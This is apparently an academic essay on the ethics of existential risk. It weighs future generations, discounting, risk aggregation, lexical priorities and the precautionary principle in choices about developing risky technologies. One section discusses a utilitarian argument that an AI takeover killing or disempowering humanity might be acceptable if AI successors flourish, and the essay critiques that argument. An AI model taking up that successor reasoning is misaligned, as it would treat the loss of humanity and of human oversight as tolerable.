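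A major technology changes where people across a whole population work, whom they meet and when they have children. After some generations, the world with the technology and the world without it therefore contain different people. Parfit's example is a cheap energy policy that warms the climate and, centuries later, kills many people in floods and droughts. Those people would never have existed under the cleaner policy, so the cheap policy was not worse for any of them. Similarly, the poor generations under the ban would not have been richer without it, because other people would have lived instead. A narrow view therefore gives no weight to their poverty or to extinction, and does not support even the modest wish that future people fare well if they exist.

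According to Parfit, the philosopher David Boonin agrees that such a policy makes things go much worse but denies that it is wrong, much as it may not be wrong to keep money that could save a distant child. Parfit replies that the comparison works only when the better choice requires a sacrifice. If Clare could wait without anyone sacrificing anything, it is hard to see what would excuse her.

### Whether existing can be a benefit

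Parfit's own solution is a wide person-affecting view. He argues that if someone has a good life, coming into existence was good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On this view, one outcome is worse than another if the people who would exist in it would benefit less than the people who would exist in the other. Having Clare's first child is therefore the worse outcome, because that child gains 40 years and the second would gain 80. The thousand-year lives would be very good for the people who had them, but Parfit thought this benefit much smaller than the benefit of humanity's survival to later people. He concluded that it would also be wrong to increase or ignore existential risks. The wide view therefore makes existential risk the deciding question, for much the same reasons as the total view does.

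Some philosophers prefer a two-tier view, on which the benefit of existing counts for less than an equal benefit to someone who will exist anyway. This view weakens the argument less than it seems. If each of the $10^{16}$ future people in the earlier estimate counted only a thousandth as much as a living person, together they would still count more than a thousand times as much as the present population.

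Parfit objects that both two-tier and narrow views can go round in a circle. He compares three outcomes, in each of which one of three people never exists:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he does better in B, so B is better than A on this view. For the same reason, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, which is a serious defect in a view meant to guide a choice among developing now, developing later and never developing. On the wide view, all three outcomes are equally good.

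Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot reject anything, so extinction might seem to wrong only those it kills. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply that contractualism does not rule out a claim to come into existence. They add that such a claim need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit, which removes many of the objections.

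Even on the wide view, the better outcome is not always the one we ought to choose. Parfit allowed that we might owe a smaller benefit to people alive now rather than a larger one to people who may never exist, just as parents may save their own child rather than several strangers. Someone could agree that extinction would be by far the worst outcome and still think society ought to build a risky technology for the sake of the sick and old. Parfit warned that if every generation reasoned this way, they might together wreck the Earth.

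### The asymmetry about happy and miserable lives

Most people believe that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering, but see no duty to create a happy child. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry. It seems at first to favour extinction, because some of the billions of people still to come will have lives not worth living. Their misery is a reason not to create them, and if the happiness of the others is no reason to create them, it would be better to have no more children.

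Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow, because it assumes that something bad and something neutral always add up to something bad. He considers a world with one person, Afryea, and two ways of adding people to it:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No one added | 5 | – | – |
| 2. Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

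Outcome 3 seems better than outcome 2, since the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If adding lives worth living is neutral, outcome 1 is not better than outcome 2. Outcome 1 therefore cannot be better than outcome 3, because it would then also be better than outcome 2. So adding a miserable life along with a happy one need not make the world worse.

Neutral additions can also cancel good things, which makes human survival harder to defend. Suppose that Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok comes into existence with a welfare of 1. A world in which both have 5 would be better than this one, because it is more equal and has more total welfare. But that world differs from the original only by adding a life worth living, so it is not better than the original. The world with Afryea's gain is therefore not better than the original either. A technology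 that saves humanity brings many new people into existence, and on this view their existence could cancel the value of its other benefits. The asymmetry then makes survival and extinction hard to rank.

In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) proposes an explanation of the asymmetry that also covers Clare's case. He compares creating people to making promises. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. If Clare is going to have a child, she should have the one who will live longer, but she need not have one at all. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise Frick's later work in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but still judge his account more plausible than earlier attempts.

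Conditional reasons alone would favour the technology over the ban, however likely the technology was to cause extinction, because extinction leaves nobody with a poor life. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that the happiness in a future life can justify creating it but never requires us to, which makes continuing humanity permissible but not obligatory. On both accounts, the happy lives that extinction would prevent do not make existential risk the deciding question.

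### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Frick nevertheless thinks that we have strong reasons to prevent extinction. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he bases them on the value of humanity itself rather than on the number of happy lives. He argues that anyone who recognises humanity's value should want it to continue, just as people who value a great work of art want it to last without wanting as many copies as possible.

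On the view that what matters is that humanity continues, extinction is a great loss but not an astronomical one, because a future with a million times as many people need not be a million times as important. Extinction risk would weigh very heavily, but large enough benefits to living people could still outweigh it. Permanent stagnation would matter far less, because the poor generations under the ban would keep humanity going. Someone who holds this view is therefore likely to prefer the ban in cases where the total view favours the technology.

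Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. He also notes that anyone who wants to preserve valuable things should be troubled by how humanity treats other species. These doubts seem to weaken the view but not refute it, since people can value something they know is badly flawed. Another problem is that a technology could change our descendants so much that humanity as we know it would be lost, even if no one died in a catastrophe.

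### What discounting does

Pure time discounting gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. It is different from allowing for the chance that humanity will not survive, and from giving less weight to extra income because later people will be richer. At a yearly discount rate $\rho$, a constant stream of value $v$ a year that lasts for ever is worth

$$\int_0^\infty v\,e^{-\rho t}\,dt=\frac{v}{\rho}.$$

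With a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future is worth only 100 years at its present level. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth one year at that level, the same as making life 10% better for about ten years, so present benefits are large enough to matter again in the comparison.

| Yearly discount rate | Value of an endless future | Value of one percentage point less risk | When a million lives count as much as one life today |
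|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years | after 13,800 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year | after 1,400 years |
| 3% | 33 years | 4 months | after 460 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 10 weeks | after 280 years |

Discounting also makes people less willing to take a risk now for lasting safety. Suppose a technology would permanently end a background risk $h$ of 0.1% a year. At a discount rate $\rho$ of 1%, the future is worth $v/(\rho+h)$, or about 91 years, with that risk and 100 years without it. The technology is therefore worth having only if its transition risk is below about 9%. With no discounting, the limit would be close to 100%, because a civilisation that would otherwise last a thousand years on average could last almost indefinitely.

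Economists' models of such choices usually include a discount rate, but discounting is hard to defend as a moral principle. A pure rate of 1% a year implies that we should let a million people die in the year 3500 to save one person today, so anyone who rejects that trade must also reject the rate. A much lower rate is easier to accept, but it gives future people most of the weight they would have without discounting.

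### When everyone might die and when most people will

The discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper included a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people. If we count only the life-years of people now alive, that launch scores the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live afterwards. The second launch would leave about 240 million people, and if they had a 90% chance of rebuilding civilisation, humanity would keep roughly 90% of its expected future. After the first launch, it would keep only 3%. This view therefore ranks the second launch far above the first, even though it is certain to kill nearly eight billion people and both outcomes are terrible. Valuing humanity for its own sake leads to the same ranking.

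Even slight concern for later generations would break the tie and make the example an argument against the gamble. Almost everyone would reject a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live longer. If the gamble is worse than that launch, it is hard to see how anyone could accept it.

Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the second case leads to very unequal outcomes. The inequality is a reason to prefer the gamble. The point about killing has less force here, because in both cases the deaths result from a launch that people chose.

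### If AI replaces humanity

A large asteroid could end civilisation on Earth and leave nothing in its place. Some utilitarians argue that if AI systems killed or permanently disempowered humanity, they might go on to build a civilisation of their own, with vast numbers of minds whose lives had value. These utilitarians hold that anyone who counts welfare impartially shouldn't care whether those minds are biological. On this argument, the astronomical stakes apply to the asteroid but not to most AI takeovers. The case for delaying AI would then depend mainly on the interests of people now alive, some of whom would die waiting for the medicine AI could bring. Supporters of this argument compare an AI takeover to the normal replacement of each generation by the next, and suspect that those who disagree favour their own species.

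Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about all kinds of minds, but they think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with an AI that kills everyone and then covers the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that no one is there to watch. Both authors also consider killing everyone a terrible wrong, whatever comes afterwards.

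The comparison with generations is weak as well. The essay *‘Humanity’* observes that humanity would remain the same thing even if different people replaced everyone now alive. Parents also pass on much of what they value, and children don't usually kill their parents to take their place. These points matter most to someone who values humanity itself or believes that living people have rights. A strict utilitarian can set them aside, but still needs to know how good the AI civilisation would be.

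Let $s$ be the expected value of that civilisation as a share of the value of the human future it replaces. An AI takeover then loses a share $1-s$ of that value. By the earlier exchange rate, reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten million years if $s$ were 0, and still about a million years if $s$ were 0.9. The argument against delay therefore succeeds only if $s$ is extremely close to 1 or above it.

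Supporters of the successor argument sometimes say that we know too little to assume that an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, but that uncertainty isn't a reason to think that $s$ equals 1. Yudkowsky and Soares have no direct evidence about the values of a future superintelligence either, though the stakes remain vast even if $s$ is only modestly below 1. The successor argument does show that, for anyone who holds the total view, "AI kills everyone" is an incomplete description of a catastrophe.

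Even the word "extinction" can hide this disagreement. In *Discussion Thread*, a debate on the EA Forum, the organisers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. One participant objected that, under this definition, an AI takeover that wiped out humanity would not count as extinction if the AI survived. The participant used the ordinary meaning when voting instead.

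### Futures that are worse than extinction

Some participants in the same debate doubted that survival would be good at all. They feared that humanity would treat digital minds as it now treats farm animals, or spread suffering through space. Negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, do not consider extinction bad in itself. But Mogensen points out that they cannot simply welcome human extinction, because animals would go on suffering without us.

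The scale of the possible future adds to this worry. The essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future lies in scenarios where our descendants settle space. The huge number of future people that makes extinction seem so bad would also make the suffering vast if their lives were miserable.

The option with the lower existential risk can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and a future of great suffering is worth −1. Abstaining has a 90% probability of leading to a good future and a 10% probability of leading to extinction, so its expected value is 0.90. Developing the technology has a 94% probability of leading to a good future and a 6% probability of leading to great suffering, so its existential risk is lower, but its expected value is also lower,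 at 0.88. The gap in expected value grows if suffering counts for more than happiness.

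## Why adding up small risks threatens paralysis

Views that put existential risk first seem to support a simple rule: never run such a risk for the sake of an ordinary benefit. The rule sounds sensible for engineered plagues, but almost every new technology carries at least a little existential risk. A faster computer helps people who design weapons, and a cheaper way of making vaccines may also be a cheaper way of making germs. This gives an argument against nearly all innovation:

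1. Any existential risk, however small, outweighs any ordinary benefit.
2. Almost every new technology carries some existential risk.
3. So humanity should develop almost no new technologies.

A rule that forbids every option carrying existential risk also forbids abstaining from a technology. A society that stopped inventing would remain exposed to asteroids, new diseases and the weapons it already has, and some of the inventions it gave up might have protected it. The paralysis problem is that such a rule forbids developing a technology, abstaining from it and everything in between.

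The first premise is exaggerated, but not by much. On the earlier estimate of $10^{16}$ future people, an extinction risk of one in a billion would outweigh the benefit of a technology that improved every current life by 0.1%. Hardly anyone could show that a technology's risk was that low.

Two other arguments in ethics have similar names. The paralysis argument of William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen concerns people who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Even a drive to the shops changes who is born later, and so leads to countless harms and benefits. If the harms count for more than the benefits, it seems best to do as little as possible. This argument doesn't depend on any risk of extinction, and its conclusion is inaction, which a rule against all existential risk forbids. Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis starts from the possibility that the universe contains infinite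 amounts of good and bad. Nothing anyone did could then change the total, so there would be no reason to choose one action over another.

### How small risks add up

One reply is that very small risks don't matter. A single small risk may not, but a long series does. If humanity develops 1,000 technologies, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

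$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

A million technologies that each carry a one-in-a-million risk give the same result. The total depends on the cumulative risk defined in the first section, which is the number of technologies multiplied by the risk of each.

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put balls back, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided drawing a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

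Bostrom's example is nuclear weapons. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In that case, any government that banned the research would have had to explain why or leave curious physicists to work it out, and the secret would eventually have spread to people willing to destroy cities.

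The vulnerable world hypothesis holds, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom mostly discusses a version in which the disaster kills at least 15% of the world's population or more than halves the world economy for over a decade, but he also defines one for existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

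The 63% figure assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose we are 90% sure that the urn has no black balls, and think there is a 10% chance that one ball in every hundred is black. The next ball still has a 0.1% chance of being black. But the chance of drawing at least one black ball in 1,000 draws is just under 10%, because the urn probably has none. This is much lower than 63%, but still far too high to ignore.

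Humanity has survived many more than 1,000 inventions, so their average risk of ending civilisation must be far below 0.1%. But that survival doesn't rule out a much smaller risk. If each invention had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million of them.

More seriously, the sum counts only dangers. Bostrom observes that people can close a vulnerability by developing an affordable defence against it. Some beneficial technologies therefore make later destructive ones less dangerous, and a total that leaves them out is a poor guide to whether humanity should stop developing new technologies.

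### Limits on the risk of a single act

If zero risk is too strict a standard, we might set a limit for each act, such as 1 in 10,000. A laboratory could then run an experiment with a risk below the limit if the benefits were good enough, but no benefit could justify an experiment with a risk above it. However, a limit on each act does not limit the total risk. If every act carries the highest permitted risk $p$, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after about $0.693/p$ acts, which is about 7,000 acts for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

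A much lower limit would postpone the problem. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* derives such a limit from the number of expected deaths. In a world of six billion people, a 1 in 6 billion chance of destroying the Earth means one expected death, which no one would call negligible in an ordinary experiment. The acceptable risk must therefore be much lower than 1 in 6 billion, even before counting the loss of future generations.

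| Highest risk permitted for each act | Acts that give a 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 700,000 |
| 1 in 6 billion | about 4 billion |

The last limit would keep humanity safe for a very long time, but almost nothing could pass it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why, using the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If physicists argue that a disaster is practically impossible, their argument still has some chance of containing a mistake. The risk can't be lower than that chance multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument does contain a mistake.

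Suppose the acceptable risk is 1,000 expected deaths, or about 1.5 in 10 million, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the chance of disaster must be below 0.15%. Under the limit of 1 in 6 billion, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 600,000. Most new technologies cannot be shown to be that safe, so a very low limit leads back to a general prohibition.

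Whether an activity meets a risk limit also depends on how we divide it up. Suppose a research programme consists of 50 experiments, each with a risk of 1 in 20,000. Each experiment is within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the programme as a whole has a risk of about 1 in 400, which is 25 times the limit. The experiments themselves don't determine whether we should count them as one act or 50, so a developer could win approval for almost any project by applying for permission one small step at a time.

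### Priorities that no benefit can outweigh

A rule that forbids risking extinction, whatever the benefits, gives survival what philosophers call lexical priority. The name comes from dictionaries, where words are ordered by their second letter only when they share the first. Likewise, ordinary benefits would matter only when options were equally good for survival.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem that risk poses for absolute moral rules, such as a ban on killing innocent people. In their example, as set out in Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Under your moral theory, you must kill deliberate attackers to defend others but must never kill an innocent person, and you can't tell whether the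 skiers know what they are doing.

Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that they are innocent is below 10%, and that chance is 9% for each of two skiers. You may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that every lexical priority has this problem. A rule with zero tolerance for risk forbids nearly everything, since almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. A rule that applies only when the bad outcome is certain almost never applies, and for extinction it would permit a technology with a 99% chance of killing everyone. Any threshold in between conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both.

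Huemer uses criminal trials to show how badly the obvious repair works, which is to apply the limit to everything a person or society does. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the limit, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials, so society would have to close the courts. If each jury counts the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof must rise towards certainty as trials accumulate. If it counts only its own members' past verdicts, one jury could convict a defendant on evidence that would be insufficient for another.

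A limit on total existential risk would fail in much the same way. Suppose humanity allowed itself a 10% risk for all time, and nuclear weapons had already used up nine tenths of that allowance. Later generations would have to refuse almost every technology, including some that would make nuclear war less likely. Giving each country or generation its own allowance would avoid this, but it would leave the total unlimited.

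Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a claim against you based on the chance that he is innocent, but nobody has a claim based on the combined chance that at least one of them is, so it is consistent to shoot both. Huemer objects to a related view that limits the risk you may impose on any one person. If the limit is 10%, a soldier may not shoot someone who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but he may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying. The reply by Aboodi and colleagues is weakest for existential risk, because every dangerous technology threatens the same people, everyone alive, so the risks to each of them add up.

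Tarsney suggests assessing each choice separately, so that a series of choices is acceptable if each choice in it is, whatever the combined risk. He admits this has an odd result. Shooting both skiers with a single bullet would be wrong if the only alternative were to leave both alone, but right if you could also have shot each of them separately. The problem is worse for technology, because a civilisation could approve 7,000 inventions one at a time, with an even chance of destroying itself, and never make a choice that is wrong on his view.

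The debate continues. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends moral constraints with formal results about different kinds of theory. Another possible defence forbids only what people intend, so a pilot may bomb a military target even if he foresees civilian deaths. A ban on intentionally causing extinction would paralyse nobody, but would have almost no effect on technology policy, since few inventors intend to cause extinction.

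Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an action with weight $W$, a probability $p$ of that harm counts with weight $pW$. Existential risk can still matter enormously, but a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough risk.

### Accepting a little more risk for faster progress

People who give most weight to the living face a similar problem. Some hold that humanity should slow down AI only if each year of delay would reduce the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. This figure is close to the world's yearly death rate of about 0.8%, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. Critics reply that a society that kept accepting a risk this large for each year of faster progress would probably destroy itself within a century. At a risk of 1% a year, it would have a 50% chance of surviving 69 years and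 a 37% chance of surviving 100.

This objection works against a standing policy but not against a single decision. Under the trade, humanity accepts a 1% risk for each year sooner a technology arrives, not for each calendar year. If humanity brought AI forward by five years, it would accept a risk of about 5% once. The cumulative risk would reach 63% only if humanity gained 100 years this way, perhaps by hurrying one technology after another.

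Defenders of the trade can therefore answer that AI is a special case, because no later technology will offer as much to people now alive at such a risk. That may be true, but people could say the same about the next technology. For someone who counts future generations fully, accepting a 1% risk even once is far too much. By the earlier exchange rate, it is ten million times the risk worth taking to avoid a year's delay.

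### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a well-known rule in environmental law for dealing with uncertain dangers, but its versions differ greatly. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 goes further, saying that activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their possible harmful effects. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that some modern versions are also stronger than Rio's, because they require caution even where it isn't cost-effective.

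The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts acting before the evidence is complete, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. He objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which put the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk. In his view such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction create risks too. For example, nobody can prove that people would never misuse a system for deflecting asteroids, or that it is safe to have no such system, so the strong principle, applied evenly, forbids both building the system and going without it.

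Sunstein also explains why the principle still seems to give clear advice. People dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, so they notice the dangers of a new technology more than the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to think of nature as benign, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. As a result, they apply the principle to the new technology but forget to apply it to a world without the technology.

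In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) try to avoid paralysis by applying the principle only to ruin, meaning total and irreversible failure. They argue that people can use cost-benefit analysis for ordinary harms but not for ruin, because the harm may be infinite and small risks of ruin accumulate until it is inevitable. They conclude that supporters of an action that might severely harm health or the environment worldwide must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

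This leaves people free to build bridges and sell bicycles, but it is little help with technologies that could either destroy or protect humanity, because developing them and abstaining both carry a risk of ruin. Treating the loss as infinite makes the two options even harder to compare. Tarsney notes that if an outcome is infinitely bad, even a minute chance of it makes an option's expected value infinitely bad. A 2% chance of infinite loss is then no better than a 90% chance. He calls the result "Pascalian paralysis". Also, as the first section showed, ruin is inevitable only if the hazard rate doesn't fall quickly enough.

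The best reason to treat the two options differently is that humanity has a long record of surviving without new technologies. Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century, so abstaining from a risky invention would be comparatively safe for a society that faced only natural dangers. But the present world has lived with nuclear weapons and modern biology for less than a century, so its survival so far is weak evidence that abstaining is safe now.

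### Defences that limit the principle

A review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a more flexible version of the principle by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Neil Manson had argued in 2002 that all versions share a core structure. Steel's structure has three parts: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution to take when a possible harm meets that standard. A requirement of proportionality keeps his version from defeating itself. Under this requirement, the version must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends, and it must favor cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

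Steel argues, for example, that unchecked climate change could be catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. A carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A principle against risking catastrophe can therefore justify the tax without also ruling it out. The reviewer complains that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

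Proportionality solves the problem when abstaining requires little sacrifice. It also favours safety tests or a short delay over a permanent ban, if they give the same protection with less sacrifice. But if abstaining could also lead to an existential catastrophe, a principle that forbids risking one rules out abstaining too, and Steel would have to reject that version of the principle. He could raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two dangers met it. This would be reasonable if the other danger were only speculative, but if both were well supported, he would be choosing the standard to get the answer he wanted.

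In *The Price of Precaution*, the philosopher Munthe (2015) accepts that halting geoengineering, AI, synthetic biology or space technology could be dangerous, because all of them may be necessary for preventing other extreme risks. He asks what lost benefits and new risks are worth accepting for the sake of precaution. Because he thinks the precautionary principle must not systematically paralyse decisions, he rejects a ban on risking any particular outcome, including the end of humanity.

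Munthe contrasts two ways of weighing harms against benefits. A risk-neutral approach gives equal weight to harms and benefits of the same expected size. The other approach gives harms extra weight, so it is worth giving up a somewhat larger benefit to avoid them. He favours a version of the second in which the risks of other options become harder to justify once an acceptable option is available. Extra weight makes a large difference when a technology offers only comfort or profit, but it doesn't change which option is less risky when both threaten the same catastrophe. If we count extinction as ten times as bad, a 2% risk and a 10% risk both become ten times as serious, and the 2% risk is still smaller.

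### Ways out of the paralysis

One way to avoid this paralysis is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that, if tiny probabilities matter, the threat of a large enough disaster could prohibit almost anything. It answers that the objection has little to do with AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for AI, and it also means a cut-off would not settle the dispute there. A cut-off would help with a new kind of battery, where the chance of an existential catastrophe is minute.

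But a cut-off has the same weakness as a limit on each act. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring improbable events makes the verdict depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The verdict on abstaining can also depend on how we divide up time. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting one more day adds a risk of less than three in a million. A government that decided each morning whether to wait another day, and ignored any risk below 1 in 100,000, would never count the danger of waiting, even though the chance of humanity being destroyed within 1,000 years would be 63%.

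Weighing risks against benefits, as Huemer suggests, avoids this because it counts every risk in proportion to its size. The total expected harm from 1,000 small risks is nearly the same however we divide them. Tomasik (2005), in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, compares two barely tested pesticides, one much more likely than the other to cause cancer. Assuming the worst about both would mean controlling them equally strictly, whereas weighing the probabilities directs more effort to the more dangerous one. He still recommends great caution with molecular nanotechnology, because the harm could last indefinitely if it goes wrong. There is also no hurry, since people can enjoy it for billions of years if it works.

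This approach permits less when the future is worth more. If existential risk stays at 20% a century, as in one of Thorstad's cases, the expected future is worth four centuries. A technology with a 0.1% risk then carries an expected loss of 0.4 years, and making life 1% better for 40 years would offset it. If the expected future is worth a billion years, the same risk carries an expected loss of a million years. No ordinary benefit is that large, so weighing permits only technologies with extremely low risks and is in practice equivalent to the original rule.

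The remaining way to avoid paralysis is to compare all the options, including abstaining, and choose the one with the lowest total existential risk. This rule never forbids every option, because at least one must have the lowest risk. A ban on all existential risk forbids both building the device from the first section and abstaining from it, while this rule supports whichever carries the lower risk.

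Developing many technologies can be safer than abstaining even when their small risks add up to a likely catastrophe. Suppose humanity faces a cumulative risk of 3 from everything else over the next few thousand years, which leaves it a 5% chance of survival. Developing 1,000 technologies with a 0.1% risk each would add 1 to the cumulative risk. If together they also removed 2 of the existing 3, the total would fall to 2 and the chance of survival would rise to about 14%, even though the technologies would have a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe.

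Comparing total risks also satisfies Huemer's principle, which a limit on the risk of each act may not. Suppose technology A lowers total risk whether or not humanity develops technology B, and B lowers it whether or not humanity develops A. Developing B then lowers the risk, and adding A lowers it further, so developing both is also right.

But the rule still lets existential risk override everything else. Suppose a new painkiller would spare a hundred million people from severe pain, but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, perhaps through some unexpected use of its chemistry, and has no effect on any other risk. The rule forbids it. Weighing the expected harm against the benefit would permit it, even on the estimate of $10^{16}$ future people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, while relief worth only a thousandth of a life to each patient would add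 up to 100,000 lives.

In practice, nobody could tell whether the painkiller would raise or lower existential risk overall, since healthier people might also do more to prevent catastrophes. If the two possibilities balanced exactly, we could decide based on its ordinary benefits. But any slight reason to think it was more likely to raise the risk would rule it out, however much pain it relieved. We could avoid this by ignoring differences in risk below one in a million, but about 700,000 such decisions could then add up to a 50% chance of catastrophe.

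The rule is also very demanding for people who have no risky technology to consider. Huemer discusses the view that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living. On that view, with zero tolerance for risk, every charitable donation would have to go to art as long as the money had some chance of producing a masterpiece. Similarly, if minimizing existential risk always came first, a government could not build a hospital when spending the money on asteroid detection instead would reduce that risk by even one in a trillion.

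## Comparing the risk of developing with the risk of abstaining

To choose the option with the lowest total existential risk, we first have to know what belongs in each total. If humanity develops a technology, it faces:

- the transition risk of first deploying it
- any new hazard that lasts as long as the technology exists, such as misuse or accidents
- whatever background risk the technology doesn't remove

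If humanity abstains, it faces the whole background risk, including the part the technology would have removed. It may also face permanent stagnation, if there is no good future without the technology.

The proportion of transition risk differs greatly between technologies. The first atomic test carried some transition risk, but nearly all the danger of nuclear weapons has come from their continued existence since then. A system for deflecting asteroids would have almost no transition risk, so the comparison would depend on whether it removed more natural risk than the risk of misuse it added.

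### The highest acceptable transition risk

Let $r$ be the transition risk, $h_0$ the yearly hazard if humanity abstains, and $h_1$ the yearly hazard after a successful deployment. The second hazard includes both the old dangers that remain and the new ones the technology creates. Humanity survives for $T$ years with probability $(1-r)e^{-h_1T}$ if it develops the technology and $e^{-h_0T}$ if it abstains. Developing is therefore safer if

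$$(1-r)e^{-h_1T} > e^{-h_0T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r < 1-e^{-(h_0-h_1)T}.$$

Suppose the technology would cut the hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.01%:

| Years considered | Chance of survival if humanity abstains | Chance of survival after a safe deployment | Highest acceptable transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 59% |
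| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% | 99.99% |

The limit rises with the horizon because humanity takes the transition risk once, while the benefit of a lower hazard keeps growing. With these hazards, developing a device with a 2% transition risk is more dangerous than abstaining over the next 20 years, but safer over any period longer than about 22 years.

People who count future generations have no reason to stop at a century, so it may seem that they should choose an enormous $T$ and accept almost any risk. But the limit depends on how long the two hazards differ, which may be much shorter than humanity's future. Suppose that a society that abstained would find another way to bring its hazard down to 0.01% after 40 years. From then on both paths would be equally safe, and the limit would stay at 3.5% even if we looked a million years ahead. When the hazards vary over time, we add up the gap between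 them:

$$r < 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T \big[h_0(t)-h_1(t)\big]\,dt\right).$$

If the technology raises the continuing hazard, the right-hand side is negative and no transition risk is low enough. For example, a technology might remove a hazard of 0.05% a year but add one of 0.07% by giving many more people access to a weapon. Even if it were deployed perfectly safely, it would reduce humanity's chance of surviving the next century by about a fiftieth. Controls on misuse might change that.

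The formula also assumes that the technology will work if it doesn't kill everyone. If there is an even chance that it turns out harmless but useless, the limit for a century falls from 8.6% to 4.5%. If abstaining has a 5% chance of leading to permanent stagnation, the limit for a century rises from 8.6% to 13%.

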